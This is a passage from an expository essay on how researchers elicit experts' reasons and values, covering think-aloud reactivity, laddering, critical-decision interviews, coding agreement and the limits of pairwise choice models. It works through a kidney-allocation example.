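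Thinking aloud can also help people who haven't been asked to explain anything. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe a 2010 study by Fox and Charness in which older adults who thought aloud while doing Raven's matrices gained an average of 11 IQ points. Younger adults didn't improve, and neither age group's performance changed on three other tasks. Fox and Charness tested whether talking helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information but found no support for this, so the reason for the gain is unknown.

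These experiments support the distinction between the two instructions better than they support the claim that plain thinking aloud is harmless. Explaining affects performance more often, and the pooled evidence for that is strong, even allowing for Ericsson's part in pooling it. But people can't yet reliably predict which tasks thinking aloud will disturb. Russo and colleagues conclude that the only real way to be sure is to add a group who do the task in silence and compare the results.

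### When there is no right answer to lose

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy, but a question of value has no correct answer to measure accuracy against. In one pair of gambles, the first offered $6.90 with a probability of 0.32, and the second offered $4.30 with a probability of 0.54. Russo and colleagues had told students to pick the higher expected payoff, so the second gamble was correct, at about $2.32 compared with $2.21. If they had asked which gamble the students preferred, someone who wanted the larger prize could have chosen the first without making a mistake. Thinking aloud might still have moved people towards the second, but the researchers couldn't have called that an improvement.

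When a question has no answer key, reactivity is the difference between what a person chooses while thinking aloud and what she would have chosen in silence. A near-zero effect on accuracy is weak evidence that this difference is small, because people who take a different route through an arithmetic problem still tend to reach the same number. The physician has no correct answer to reach, so if talking leads her to dwell on the children for longer than she otherwise would have, that might change her choice in a close case. Russo and colleagues mention some direct evidence of such effects, a 1989 study by Biehal and Chakravarti in which thinking aloud changed how people went about making a choice.

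Researchers can still use a silent group for comparison, but they have to compare choices instead of scores. They could randomly assign physicians to stay silent or think aloud, give everyone the same pairs of patients, and see whether the two groups differ in how often they favour, for example, the patient with dependents. This takes more people than most such sessions have. By the usual calculation, a study needs about 385 choices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60%. If each physician judges 20 pairs, each group needs about 20 physicians, and more in practice because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

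Whether a shift in choices would be bad depends on the researchers' goal. If they want to predict what physicians will do on a busy ward, any shift is an error. If they want a considered judgment for a policy, they may welcome some extra reflection, but they should say that they elicited values after reflection rather than everyday ones. Even then, they should be careful about asking for explanations, because being asked for reasons can lead people to pick the option that is easiest to defend.

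Some people report this kind of reflection after thinking aloud. In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) had 44 university employees narrate their thoughts while searching the web for half an hour to learn how the gut affects health. The moderator never asked for reasons. Afterwards, five participants said that thinking aloud had made them more deliberate, and one said that it "made me second guess why I was doing it that way". Three said they felt self-conscious, including one who took the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid.

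Choi and Arguello had no silent group, so these are the participants' own theories about what affected them, and Ericsson and Simon's account gives reason to doubt such theories. Still, the answers suggest that a plain instruction can lead people to ask themselves for reasons even when nobody else asks for them. The participants weren't experts in the topic they were researching, and none of the experiments described here tested experts on questions of value.

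### Reporting during the choice, afterwards, or both

A person gives a concurrent report while choosing and a retrospective report afterwards. Waiting avoids making her talk and decide at once, but she will have forgotten some of what she was thinking. Ericsson and Simon expect retrospective reports to work best right after a short task, when some of the thoughts are still in short-term memory, and worst when the researcher asks a general question at the end of a session, such as "How did you do these tasks?" The participant may then answer from her knowledge of how one ought to do such tasks.

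Russo and colleagues tried several kinds of retrospective report, each given immediately after students solved a problem silently. Some students could see only their own answer while they recalled their thoughts. They made fewer statements than students who had thought aloud, with 4.6 against 17.7 for the visual patterns and 7.6 against 10.1 for addition. Other students could see the original problem, and they made 13.3 statements about addition, more than students who added aloud. They were probably working the sum out again in part and reporting that, although the students who added aloud may also have been too busy to say everything.

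An interviewer who waits until after the choice to ask the kidney physician what she was thinking faces the same difficulty. If the physician can still see the two patient profiles, she can use them to construct a good argument for B, and neither she nor the interviewer will be able to tell that argument from a memory of what she thought. If the interviewer takes the profiles away, the physician will leave things out.

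Asking for reasons after the choice can also affect the choice itself. Some of the students' results changed even though they had solved the problems in silence, presumably because they knew they would have to report afterwards. After the first "why?", the physician also expects to be asked, and she may start preparing her answer while she reads the next pair.

Some researchers mix thinking aloud with explaining. Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, tested a computer program that helps patients choose a treatment by asking what matters most to them and displaying those features more prominently. The participants were 20 healthy volunteers, not experts, who each imagined having knee arthritis, sleep apnoea or lung cancer. Their choices had no answer key, so this study is closer to value elicitation than the puzzles are. The researchers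 asked participants to think aloud as if talking to themselves, and told them not to explain or plan what they said. If someone was silent for ten seconds, the interviewer asked them to reflect on their choices.

Bansback and colleagues say this approach interferes less with people's thinking, but they didn't compare it with silence or another kind of report. Seven participants changed their preferred treatment between an ordinary version of the decision aid and the new one. The program, the extra time spent deciding and the talking could all have contributed to these changes.

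The prompt also conflicts with the instruction to think aloud. "Keep talking" lets people continue voicing their thoughts, whereas a request to reflect back on a choice encourages them to look for reasons. The request comes just when they have gone quiet, perhaps because the decision is difficult. From then on, the transcript may contain both voiced thoughts and explanations. This needn't spoil the study if the transcript marks each prompt.

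In a session with experts, it seems best to ask for thinking aloud and for explanations separately. The physician thinks aloud while choosing, and the interviewer asks why only after recording the choice. To keep her from preparing answers, the interviewer can save the "why" questions until she has finished all the cases and then return to a few of them, though she will have forgotten more by then. The interviewer could also have half the physicians explain as they go and half only at the end. If the two halves choose differently, explaining has probably affected the choices.

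### One transcript, line by line

Suppose the kidney physician practices thinking aloud by multiplying 24 by 36, then thinks aloud while choosing between A, the 20-year-old with the perfect match, and B, the 45-year-old with the longer wait and four dependents. The interviewer waits until she has chosen before asking why. The transcript below is invented.

| | What she says | Kind of statement | What a researcher may infer |
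|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Twenty. Perfect match. Two years." | Voiced thought | She took in these facts about A. Nothing shows yet whether they count for or against. |
| 2 | "Ninety, eighty-six… four points. Not much." | Voiced thought | She compared the survival figures and thought the gap small before she chose. |
| 3 | "I'm going back up to the waiting times now." | Description | She returned to the waiting times. She may also have begun talking to the interviewer instead of to herself. |
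| 4 | "Ten years. And four kids at home. Yes, B." | Voiced thought | The wait and the children were both on her mind just before she chose. Either could be an operative reason. |
| 5 | After the question: "Ten years is long enough for anyone to wait." | Justification | She regards a long wait as a good ground for choosing B. It may or may not be what moved her. |
| 6 | "I didn't really look at the match." | Description | Line 1 shows that she did. She has forgotten, or she means that it made no difference. |
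| 7 | "I go by waiting time unless the outcomes are very different." | Description of a general rule, also serving as a justification | This is a claim to check against her other choices. It may be how she decides, or how she thinks a physician should. |

Whoever classifies the lines needs to know when the physician said each one and what the interviewer had just asked. Line 5 would be a voiced thought if she had muttered it to herself before choosing. Some lines will still be hard to classify, so it makes sense for two people to classify the transcript separately and compare their results.

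Line 4 is the most useful, but it's easy to overinterpret. A thought that comes just before a choice doesn't necessarily cause it, and the physician may have noticed the children and decided they shouldn't count. B's age may also have played a part even though she didn't mention it, since she could have reacted to it without attending to it long enough to say so.

The justification mentions only the wait. A developer who saw only line 5 might encode a strong preference for patients who have waited longest and give no weight to dependents. Researchers who also see line 4 know to check whether the dependents mattered, and they can do so by showing her the same pair again, but with no dependents for B. If she now gives the kidney to A, the children probably mattered, even though she didn't mention them when the interviewer asked her why.

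## Questions that bring out an expert's reasons

The kidney physician mentioned the children while she was choosing but left them out when the interviewer asked her to explain her choice. She may not have been hiding anything, since practiced experts notice few steps in their thinking that they could report. She can state general principles more easily than the details she reacted to in the case, because she learned the principles in words during her training.

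Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, compare expertise to fluency in a language, which nobody can explain by listing rules of grammar and pronunciation. They add that expertise often shows only on rare problems that ordinary training doesn't cover.

### Letters to smokers

A 1997 project at Aberdeen shows how far an expert's principles can differ from his practice. In *Knowledge Acquisition for Content Selection*, Reiter, Cawsey and colleagues describe building a program to write letters encouraging people to stop smoking, based on a questionnaire each smoker had filled in. They first asked one expert how to structure letters for people at different stages of readiness to quit. He and several colleagues then wrote some real letters, and none of them, including his own, had the structure he had described. He found it slow and difficult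 to reconcile the letters with his description.

Five experts (a GP, a psychologist and three hospital consultants) wrote 11 letters in total. The researchers could find plausible rules behind any one expert's letters but no consistent set that covered everyone's. Given the same smoker's questionnaire, one expert wrote a brief, informal letter, while another worked out what her cigarettes cost per year and warned her about cancer, which she hadn't listed as a worry.

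The letters didn't show why the experts differed, so the researchers asked them to think aloud into a dictaphone while writing. They hoped the experts would explain what they were doing, so the recordings probably mix voiced thoughts with explanations. Even so, the builders learned several things from them:

- Experts often classified and analysed the smoker before they began to write.
- The expert who mentioned cancer had noticed that the woman worried only about her chest, and added a sentence about other diseases.
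- Some experts, but not all, gave advice on how to quit to people who hadn't yet decided to.

One expert talked about "establishing empathy with a patient", but the builders saw no way to encode that goal in their program. A developer today could put the phrase in a language model's instructions, but would still need to know what the expert counts as empathy.

The recordings also left some of the experts' choices unexplained. The second expert gave the woman figures for the cost of smoking but none for her risk of illness. The builders could have made this a rule without knowing whether the expert wanted to avoid frightening her or just didn't have the figures to hand. Reiter and colleagues concluded that finding the reason behind every rule would take too much work, and that developers should look for reasons where they would improve the letters most.

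Three of the experts later met to discuss their differences, which the researchers presented as choices between two alternatives. One was whether a letter should admit that smoking has good effects. The experts decided it should do so briefly, in a sentence or two, for people who weren't yet planning to quit. They agreed on every question, usually quickly. Reiter and colleagues say they may have been lucky to have a cooperative group. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may avoid disagreeing with each other for professional reasons, so it is safer to record each expert's reasons separately before any meeting.

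### Asking why something matters

Laddering is an interview technique that starts from a concrete preference and asks repeatedly why it matters. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* traces it to Dennis Hinkle's 1965 dissertation, and marketing researchers later adopted it. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, describe the steps for consumers:

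1. Ask the person for a difference between the options, for instance by showing three products and asking how two of them are alike and unlike the third.
2. Ask which side of that difference they prefer.
3. Ask "Why is that important to you?", then ask the same about the answer.
4. Continue until the answers reach a personal value.

One woman began with flavoured snack chips. They had a strong taste, so she ate less, so she didn't get fat, so she had a better figure, which mattered for her self-esteem.

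The decision analyst Ralph Keeney recommends asking almost the same question about an objective, "why is that important?", to separate means from ends. If the person names something else that the objective helps to achieve, it is a means. If the person says it matters in itself, it is what Keeney calls a fundamental objective.

Suppose the physician says she prefers the patient who has waited longer. When asked why, she says people get sicker on dialysis. When asked why that matters, she says some become too ill for a transplant. When asked why again, she says, "then they've lost their chance, and they did nothing wrong". Her first two answers are factual claims that someone could check, while the last expresses a value. For her, years of waiting are partly a stand-in for declining health, and a developer who knew that might measure health directly.

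People often have no answer ready, and Reynolds and Gutman suggest then asking what would happen if the thing were missing. For example, an interviewer might ask what would go wrong if hospitals ignored waiting time. For sensitive topics, they suggest talking about a third person or coming back to the question later. They also mention that the interviewer can reveal a relevant personal fact, "typically fabricated", but call this the most dangerous option. An interviewer who wants experts to be candid shouldn't invent such a fact.

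The main risk is that asking "why" again pressures people to give another step, even if they had never thought of one. The woman may have bought the chips because she liked them and worked out the part about self-esteem during the interview. Reynolds and Gutman say that laddering causes people to think critically about these connections, so a ladder is better evidence of what someone can endorse than of what motivated them. More than twenty years after Reynolds and Gutman's early work on the method, *A hard look at hard laddering* (Phillips and Reynolds, 2009) still called for more validation of both the "soft" version (a free interview) and the "hard" version (a structured questionnaire). An interviewer should let an expert end a ladder with "it just matters" or "I don't know."

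### Going back over a real case

The critical decision method starts from something the expert actually did. In *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) adapted it from an older technique for studying critical incidents, adding questions about which cues experts noticed and how typical the situation seemed to them. According to *Critical Decision Method* on Klein's website, the method came from a project with fireground commanders for the US Army.

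The expert picks a real, non-routine case and tells the story from start to finish. The interviewer then goes back over it with her, putting events in order and marking the points where she could have acted differently. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she concluded from it and whether it reminded her of earlier cases. In a final pass, the interviewer asks what might have changed her decision, or what a less experienced colleague would have missed.

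For example, the physician might recall advising against a transplant for a man near the top of the list. The interviewer asks what she noticed first, and she says his wife answered every question for him. The interviewer asks what she concluded from that, and she says she doubted he could manage his anti-rejection drugs alone. When asked if she had seen this before, she describes a patient who lost a kidney that way. No questionnaire about age, waiting time and tissue match would have covered the wife's behavior. The physician's answers also raise the question of value of whether a patient should lose his chance because of a doctor's impression of his marriage.

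Questions about a past case can make the expert's decision seem more orderly than it was. In Klein and MacGregor's account, experts often recognise a situation as a familiar type, so they may not need to compare options side by side. If the interviewer asks an expert which options she weighed, she may describe a comparison she never made. She also knows how the case ended, and if it ended badly, she may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. The method seems better suited to finding out what experts notice than how much weight they give it.

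### Changing one feature

A counterfactual probe changes one feature of a case and asks whether the choice would change too. Zou and Xu give the most detailed advice on which feature to change. They recommend changing something the expert has assumed without saying it, because an expert who has already said "because X, therefore Y" will mostly repeat herself if asked about the absence of X. They also recommend waiting for a natural pause and asking at most one such question per stretch of reasoning, only where the conclusion depends on the reason she gave.

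The physician has said that ten years is long enough for anyone to wait. She may be assuming that B had no choice about waiting, so the interviewer asks, "Suppose he had turned down a kidney in his third year. Would you still choose him?" If she says no, she cares partly about whether the wait was the patient's fault, and a weight on years alone would misrepresent her values.

But she may never have thought about refused kidneys until the interviewer mentioned them. In that case, her answer shows what she thinks about refusals now, and the interviewer shouldn't record it as a reason for her original choice. Zou and Xu also allow a "decoy" question, in which the questioner offers a deliberately flawed inference for the expert to correct. That might work for facts, where an expert has grounds to object, but when the question is about values, a tired or polite expert could simply agree, and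 the interviewer would record the suggestion as her view.

Changing one feature can also change others in the expert's mind. If B becomes 25, she may assume that his children are very young or that the kidney will last longer. The interviewer should ask what else she now assumes. Some experts will refuse to cooperate, as the judges did with the algorithm's notes.

### A questioner who knows part of the field

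Zou and Xu's BC Protocol turns the interview into a conversation between equals. They call it "dual-expert", though only one participant is an expert in the domain. The other is a knowledge engineer, who should know enough to follow the expert without sharing all her assumptions. Zou and Xu argue that the expert would give a complete outsider a popular-science explanation, while a close colleague would skip the same steps she does.

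The questioner and the expert agree on a topic and talk through one of the expert's decisions at a time. They speak rather than write, because experts tidy their reasoning when they write. The questioner has no script and might ask the physician, "Why are you treating this as a choice between two people, and not as a rule for everyone on the list?" The questioner also decides when to stop, since the expert may stop as soon as the answer feels obvious to her. Asking for too long can produce what Zou and Xu call "rationalization noise", defensive arguments that sound coherent but had no part in the original judgment.

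Zou and Xu tested the method on judgments about fiction. Xu, the expert, wrote out his reasoning alone on 20 topics, and the two produced 20 more samples by talking. Three language models rated all 40 from 1 to 5. The dialogues scored far higher on naturalness (4.80 against 1.30), but that scale rewarded hesitation and self-correction, which are common in speech and were deliberately kept in editing. The dialogues scored about the same as the written samples on making unspoken premises explicit (2.85 against 2.88), a central purpose of the method, and lower on information density. Zou and Xu suggest that a flawed scale, an unusually articulate expert or their own lack of training could explain the null result. Any of these may be right, but they were the only pair tested, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer dialogue for bringing out hidden reasons.

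The questioner's influence is also hard to trace. Zou and Xu want the questioner to build a framework from what the expert says and the expert to correct it. Anything she doesn't bother to correct may be mistaken for her own view. Their editing then removes many of the follow-up questions and turns the rest into paragraphs, so a reader of the finished sample can't tell what the expert volunteered. Researchers who use this method for values should keep the full transcript.

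### Criteria that change when experts see outputs

Experts who write a rubric for an AI system often revise it once they see what the system produces, which researchers call criteria drift. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this with five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users. The study first circulated in 2024 and used models from that time, such as GPT-4o. Participants read a task and wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three model outputs and revised or added to their criteria.

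Before seeing any outputs, the dietitians used their professional knowledge to write criteria such as limits on added sugar. None of these criteria covered whether the answer was easy to understand, but after seeing the outputs, the dietitians added or revised an average of 4.2 such criteria. Some changes responded to mistakes, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended such diets. Other changes responded to what the outputs did well, and the experts' criteria moved closer to those of lay users and of language models given the same task.

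It's hard to say whether the outputs reminded the experts of things they already valued or gave them new preferences. Szymanski and colleagues worry that criteria may overfit to the outputs people happen to see. Nobody in the study reconsidered their criteria without seeing outputs, so some additions may just reflect more time to think.

Later work found smaller changes. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team building a chatbot for teaching advice in the summer of 2025. In three workshops, pairs of teaching experts revised criteria that the developers had drafted, then saw chatbot outputs with scores from an automated judge. When they disagreed with the scores, they clarified the criteria's wording and adjusted the scales, but made no major structural changes. This doesn't show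 that their standards were stable, because they had started from someone else's draft and couldn't rescore the outputs to see the effect of their edits.

Researchers can ask experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, ask again afterwards, and keep both versions. For each change, they can ask whether the expert had forgotten something or changed her mind.

### Turning a transcript into data

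The first step is to divide the transcript into segments that each contain one judgment or reason. The transcript needs to keep the interviewer's questions and the pauses. Leaving out pauses and "um", as the typist in the smoking project did, saves time but hides where an expert got stuck.

A researcher then codes each segment, giving it a label such as "waiting time" or "dependents". For laddering, Reynolds and Gutman also count how often one idea leads to another across interviews and draw the most common links as a tree.

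With a fixed codebook, the researchers define every code in advance, with examples, and a second coder labels the same segments without seeing the first coder's work. Suppose each coder applies "dependents" to 20 of 100 segments, and they agree on 14 of those. They also agree that the code doesn't apply to 74 others, so they agree on 88% of segments. If each had applied the label to 20% of segments at random, they would be expected to agree on 68%. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, which is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. The coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their differences, because agreement reached by discussion doesn't show that the definitions are clear.

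Agreement figures can be wrong. Zou and Xu report agreement of −0.06 between their three models on naturalness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet all three models gave the dialogues an average score of at least 4.7 and the written samples an average of at most 1.4. With that pattern, agreement across all 40 samples should be close to 1.

Good inter-rater reliability supports counts and comparisons, such as a claim that surgeons mention dependents more often than nurses do. It can't show that dependents were the actual reason for anyone's judgment, because a physician can be mistaken about her own reasons even when two coders agree perfectly about what she said.

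The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, which treats themes as interpretations that a researcher builds through repeated reading. Coders don't have to agree, and if a second person produced different themes, that wouldn't mean the first had made an error. The chatbot study also used thematic analysis without a formal check of agreement. One researcher led the coding, wrote memos about her interpretations and had co-authors challenge them.

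This kind of analysis can explain what "fairness" means to a group of physicians, backed by passages that readers can judge for themselves. It isn't enough to justify a claim that 40% of physicians value fairness, or to produce training labels that other people are supposed to reproduce. To encode a preference, a reasonable approach is to interpret a few interviews closely, write a codebook from them, and have two people apply it to the rest.

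Finally, the researcher gives the expert a summary of her reasons. A tidy summary is easy to accept, so "Which line would you change first?" is a better question than "Is this right?" If she revises a reason, the researcher should keep her original words with the revision.

### One session in order

A session with the kidney physician could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Instruction.** The interviewer explains that there is no answer key for the choices and that nobody is assessing her.
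2. **Practice item.** She does a short sum aloud, then a practice pair that the researchers won't analyse.
3. **Silent choice.** She decides several pairs without talking or giving reasons.
4. **Think-aloud choice.** She decides several new pairs while voicing her thoughts, and the interviewer says only "keep talking". The researchers assign pairs to the two conditions at random for each physician.
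5. **Probes.** The interviewer returns to two or three of the think-aloud pairs. Open questions come first, then "why is that important?", and changed features last, because they introduce the most new material.
6. **Summary.** The interviewer reads back her main reasons and asks what she would change.
7. **Repeat item.** She decides two of the silent pairs again, one that turns on something the probes covered and one that doesn't.

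The probes should cover only a few cases. In the chatbot study, Szymanski and colleagues report that the experts found it too tedious to rate whole conversations and justify each rating, and the developers took over the task.

The two repeated pairs help researchers separate ordinary inconsistency from the effect of the interview. If physicians change their choices on both pairs about equally often, those choices were probably unsteady before the interview. If they change mostly on the pair related to the probes, the probes have probably influenced their views, and the researchers need to decide whether to encode the earlier or later choices.

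## How reasons change the reading of a recorded preference

Researchers usually encode the choices from a session like this with one standard formula, which doesn't use the transcript.

### The usual formula

The formula gives each option a utility, which is a number for how good the option is in the eyes of the person choosing. The utility is a weighted sum of the option's features. For a kidney patient described by just two features, it looks like this:

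> utility = (weight for years × years gained) + (weight for dependents × number of dependents)

The chance that someone chooses A over B depends on the difference between the two utilities, uA and uB:

> chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If the utilities are equal, the chance is 0.5. A difference of 1.5 makes it 0.82, and a difference of 5 makes it more than 0.99. The formula gives a chance because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry or logit model, and they fit it by finding the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. The British professionals treated a year of age as equivalent to 0.48 years of waiting, and that figure is a ratio of two such weights.

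A researcher who uses the formula makes strong assumptions. The weights have to stay the same from one pair to the next. The features have to add up independently, so having two dependents counts as much for a patient of 25 as for a patient of 60. Every difference has to count in proportion to its size, so a four-year gap in waiting time matters twice as much as a two-year gap, and no gap is too small to matter.

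### Two experts who make the same choice

Suppose two physicians see a new pair of patients. Patient A would gain 12 years of life from the transplant and has two dependents. Patient B would gain 9 years and has no dependents. The life-years physician weighs only years gained, at 0.5 per year, and the dependents physician weighs only dependents, at 0.75 each.

The life-years physician assigns a utility of 6 to A and 4.5 to B. The dependents physician assigns 1.5 to A and 0 to B. The difference is 1.5 in both cases, so each physician chooses A with probability 0.82. Both physicians then choose between patient C, who would gain 12 years and has no dependents, and patient D, who would gain 9 years and has two.

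| Choice | Life-years physician | Dependents physician |
|---|---|---|
| A (12 years, 2 dependents) over B (9 years, none) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| C (12 years, none) over D (9 years, 2 dependents) | 0.82 | 0.18 |

A developer who has recorded only the physicians' choices between A and B can't predict what either physician will do with C and D. Showing the physicians A and B a thousand more times wouldn't help, because it would only measure the difference of 1.5 more precisely, and many pairs of weights produce that difference. If the developer splits the credit evenly between years and dependents, with 0.25 for each year and 0.375 for each dependent, the system will have no preference between C and D, although both physicians have a clear one.

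When two physicians both choose A, the interviewer can ask why. If one says "three more years" and the other says "the two children", the developer can tell the physicians apart without showing them another pair of options.

### Would a few more comparisons do the same?

A statistician could reply that the researchers didn't need to ask for reasons, because they could have shown patients C and D to both physicians. If the two kinds of physician are equally common, a single answer about that pair identifies a physician's kind 82% of the time. The majority of three answers is right 91% of the time, and the majority of five 95%. Asking until one side is two answers ahead also gives 95% accuracy and takes about three questions on average. The researchers should vary the patients a little, since a physician who sees the same pair again may just repeat her earlier answer.

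A better pair of patients distinguishes the physicians even faster. If one patient would gain 18 years and has no dependents, and the other would gain 8 years and has four dependents, the life-years physician picks the first patient more than 99% of the time, while the dependents physician does so about 5% of the time. One answer then identifies the physician correctly about 97% of the time.

This reply is strong, and I think it succeeds for the example given. The value of a stated reason depends on how likely it is to be the one that drove the choice. If physicians name the reason that drove their choice 82% of the time, asking for it provides exactly as much information as one comparison between C and D. Comparisons also avoid the risk that explaining one choice will change the next.

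However, the extra pair was easy to choose because we already knew the two possible explanations. With six features, a physician might be weighing any of 63 combinations, without counting differences in how heavily they weigh each feature. Six perfectly reliable answers could be just enough to distinguish these combinations, but if the answers are as noisy as those between C and D, it takes at least about 19. Researchers can use a reason to choose which pair to try next, so in practice it makes sense to ask for a reason and then test it with a comparison.

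Comparisons also can't reveal a feature that the researchers left off the list, such as shortness of breath in the COPD workshop. And the calculation assumes that people decide by adding up weighted features.

### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Keswani and colleagues tested that assumption by listening to people decide. They recruited their 20 members of the public in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and interviewed them online between January and July 2024. The interviewer asked each person to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing rules for allocating kidneys from scratch.

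Participants first said which features of a patient should count and which shouldn't. They then chose between two patients three times. The interviewer asked them to think out loud and also encouraged them to give their reasoning, so the transcripts mix voiced thoughts with explanations. Each profile listed:

- the years of life the transplant would add
- the number of dependents
- the level of obesity
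- the hours the patient would work each week afterwards
- the years on the waiting list
- the number of serious crimes committed

A short computer program built the first comparison for each participant by setting two features they had called relevant against each other, with everything else equal. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone. The researchers picked them because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers when shown the same comparisons again.

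In the first shared comparison, 14 of the 20 people chose patient A. A had two dependents to B's one, would gain about five more years of life and had a normal weight, while B had waited two years longer and would work more hours. One person who chose A said that everything relevant favoured A and refused to consider time on the waiting list. Another considered it, decided two years was too small a gap to matter, and chose based on years of life. A third gave A three points and B two, then added that dependents and years of life should weigh more anyway. If B had waited ten years longer instead of two, the person who ignored the waiting list should still choose A, but the person who dismissed the small gap would have to reconsider.

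In the other shared comparison, 12 of the 20 participants chose A, who would gain 10 years and had a dependent, over B, who would gain 20 years and had none. One of them felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A for having waited longer. Another imagined that the dependent was a child, who would be a young adult after ten years, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." If A and B had waited equally long, only the second participant would still have had a reason to choose A. These two participants are real counterparts of the life-years and dependents physicians.

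Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or weighed a feature in some other non-linear way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them explained that whether one child or two might lose a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. That threshold came partly from the interviewer, who had told everyone that people survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average.

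Participants could also agree that a feature mattered but have different reasons. Some counted past drinking or smoking against a patient because it suggested that the patient wouldn't look after a new kidney. Others counted it because they held the patient responsible for becoming ill. Both groups could give the feature the same negative weight. But if a patient had been sober for ten years, the first group would have much less reason to worry, while the second would still hold the patient responsible.

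Four participants changed an opinion during the interview. Two of them changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons, so the questions seem to have altered the preferences they were supposed to explain. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. A forced choice between A and B would have recorded these six the same way as people who had no doubts.

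Near the end, participants rated how well five strategies described their own decisions. The strategies included following their gut, using if-then rules, and giving each feature a weight and comparing the totals. Most said weights fitted best, which is the strongest evidence in the study for the usual formula, but they could say only which features weighed more, without giving numbers. Keswani and colleagues put less trust in these ratings than in what people said while choosing, because many participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Thirteen participants thought AI might help with allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a good deal of human oversight.

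Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions. I think their interviews support a narrower claim, that people often describe their decisions in ways that don't fit a weighted sum. Three choices per person are too few to fit any model, so the researchers couldn't check how well a weighted sum would have predicted those choices, and it might have done well. They also used two pairs they knew were difficult, which probably made more people unsure or led them to change their minds. The interviews also don't show how physicians would decide. They might use thresholds more often, since clinical guidelines contain many cut-offs, or they might have steadier priorities.

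### Why a threshold defeats a weighted sum

Suppose a physician cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, and that having any adds 1.5 to the patient's utility. She picks a patient with one dependent over an otherwise identical patient with none 82% of the time. If one patient has two dependents and the other has one, she picks each half the time.

A weighted sum has to treat one dependent against none the same as two against one, because the difference is one dependent in both pairs. If a statistician fits it to equal numbers of each pair, it predicts 66% for both and is wrong about both. For four dependents against none it predicts 93%, when the true figure is still 82%. No other weight would fix this. If a second dependent adds nothing, the weight must be zero, and then the first dependent adds nothing either.

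The statistician can fix this by replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature, or by giving each number its own weight, as health researchers often do with the levels of a feature. This kind of threshold is a problem only for the simplest version of the formula. With enough choices, a statistician might notice the pattern without hearing a reason, but the physician could point it out in one sentence.

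A threshold on differences causes more trouble. One participant in the kidney interviews said that years of life came first, and that dependents mattered only when the years were close. Suppose that "close" means within three years, and take these patients:

- Patient E would gain 14 years and has no dependents.
- Patient F would gain 12 years and has one dependent.
- Patient G would gain 10 years and has two dependents.

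E and F are close in years, so F wins on dependents. F and G are also close in years, so G wins on dependents. E and G are four years apart, so E wins. No utilities can match these choices, because F's would have to be higher than E's, G's higher than F's, and E's higher than G's. A statistician who fits the usual formula anyway will treat some of the answers as noise, even though the person followed one rule every time.

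This doesn't mean a hospital should use the rule. When all three patients are waiting for one kidney, it doesn't settle who should get the kidney, and someone who saw that their choices formed a circle might well want to change the rule. But the researchers can discuss that with her only if they know the rule, because from her choices alone she would look inconsistent.

### Priorities that a pair of patients can't show

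The difficulty so far has been in how a person compares two patients. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that some of what people value can't appear in such a comparison. Their paper is theoretical and uses simulations instead of participants. They start from the idea of internal pluralism, which is that one person can hold several priorities, each with real authority over her.

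They describe each priority as a ranking of whole decision rules, which say what to do in every possible case. Some priorities are easy to apply to one case at a time. If a physician wants each kidney to add as many years of life as possible, she can compare any two patients without knowing about anyone else. But suppose she also wants older patients to receive a fair share of all the kidneys transplanted in a year. Whether this kidney should go to the 45-year-old then depends on who received the others. The two patients' profiles don't show that, so she has to guess or set this priority aside.

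Flanigan and Si call priorities like this inseparable. They show that the most strongly inseparable ones do not affect comparisons of single cases, so a researcher who suspects that a physician holds such a priority can't find out by showing her more pairs. Weaker forms do affect her answers, but a researcher who assumes that she judges each case on its own will misread the effect, perhaps as inconsistency.

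This answers the statistician better than an argument about the number of comparisons, because here no number would be enough. The physician could reveal the priority by saying, "It depends how many older patients got one this year." Researchers could also learn it without asking for a reason, by having her choose between two whole policies with a summary of who would receive kidneys under each. So the result applies only to comparisons between patients, which most of these studies use.

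The paper doesn't measure how often people hold inseparable priorities, but the kidney interviews contain hints that some do. Three participants didn't want criminal records to count because existing biases in society could then make treatment even more unequal, a concern about the whole system rather than any two patients.

The other problem that Flanigan and Si describe is indecision. Suppose a physician comparing two patients finds strong reasons to favor each, worth 0.4 apiece. In another pair, the patients are nearly identical, and she finds reasons worth only 0.01 for each. The difference is zero in both cases, so the usual formula gives each patient a 0.5 probability of being chosen. Yet she is torn over the first pair and indifferent about the second. Flanigan and Si illustrate the first case with a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers, and the second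 with one that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.

Their model keeps the two totals separate. The sum (0.8 or 0.02 in the example) measures how strongly the person's priorities bear on the choice. If the sum is very low, she is indifferent. If it is high and the difference between the totals is small by comparison, she is in conflict. They show that their model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when every priority can be applied case by case and any indecision is random noise.

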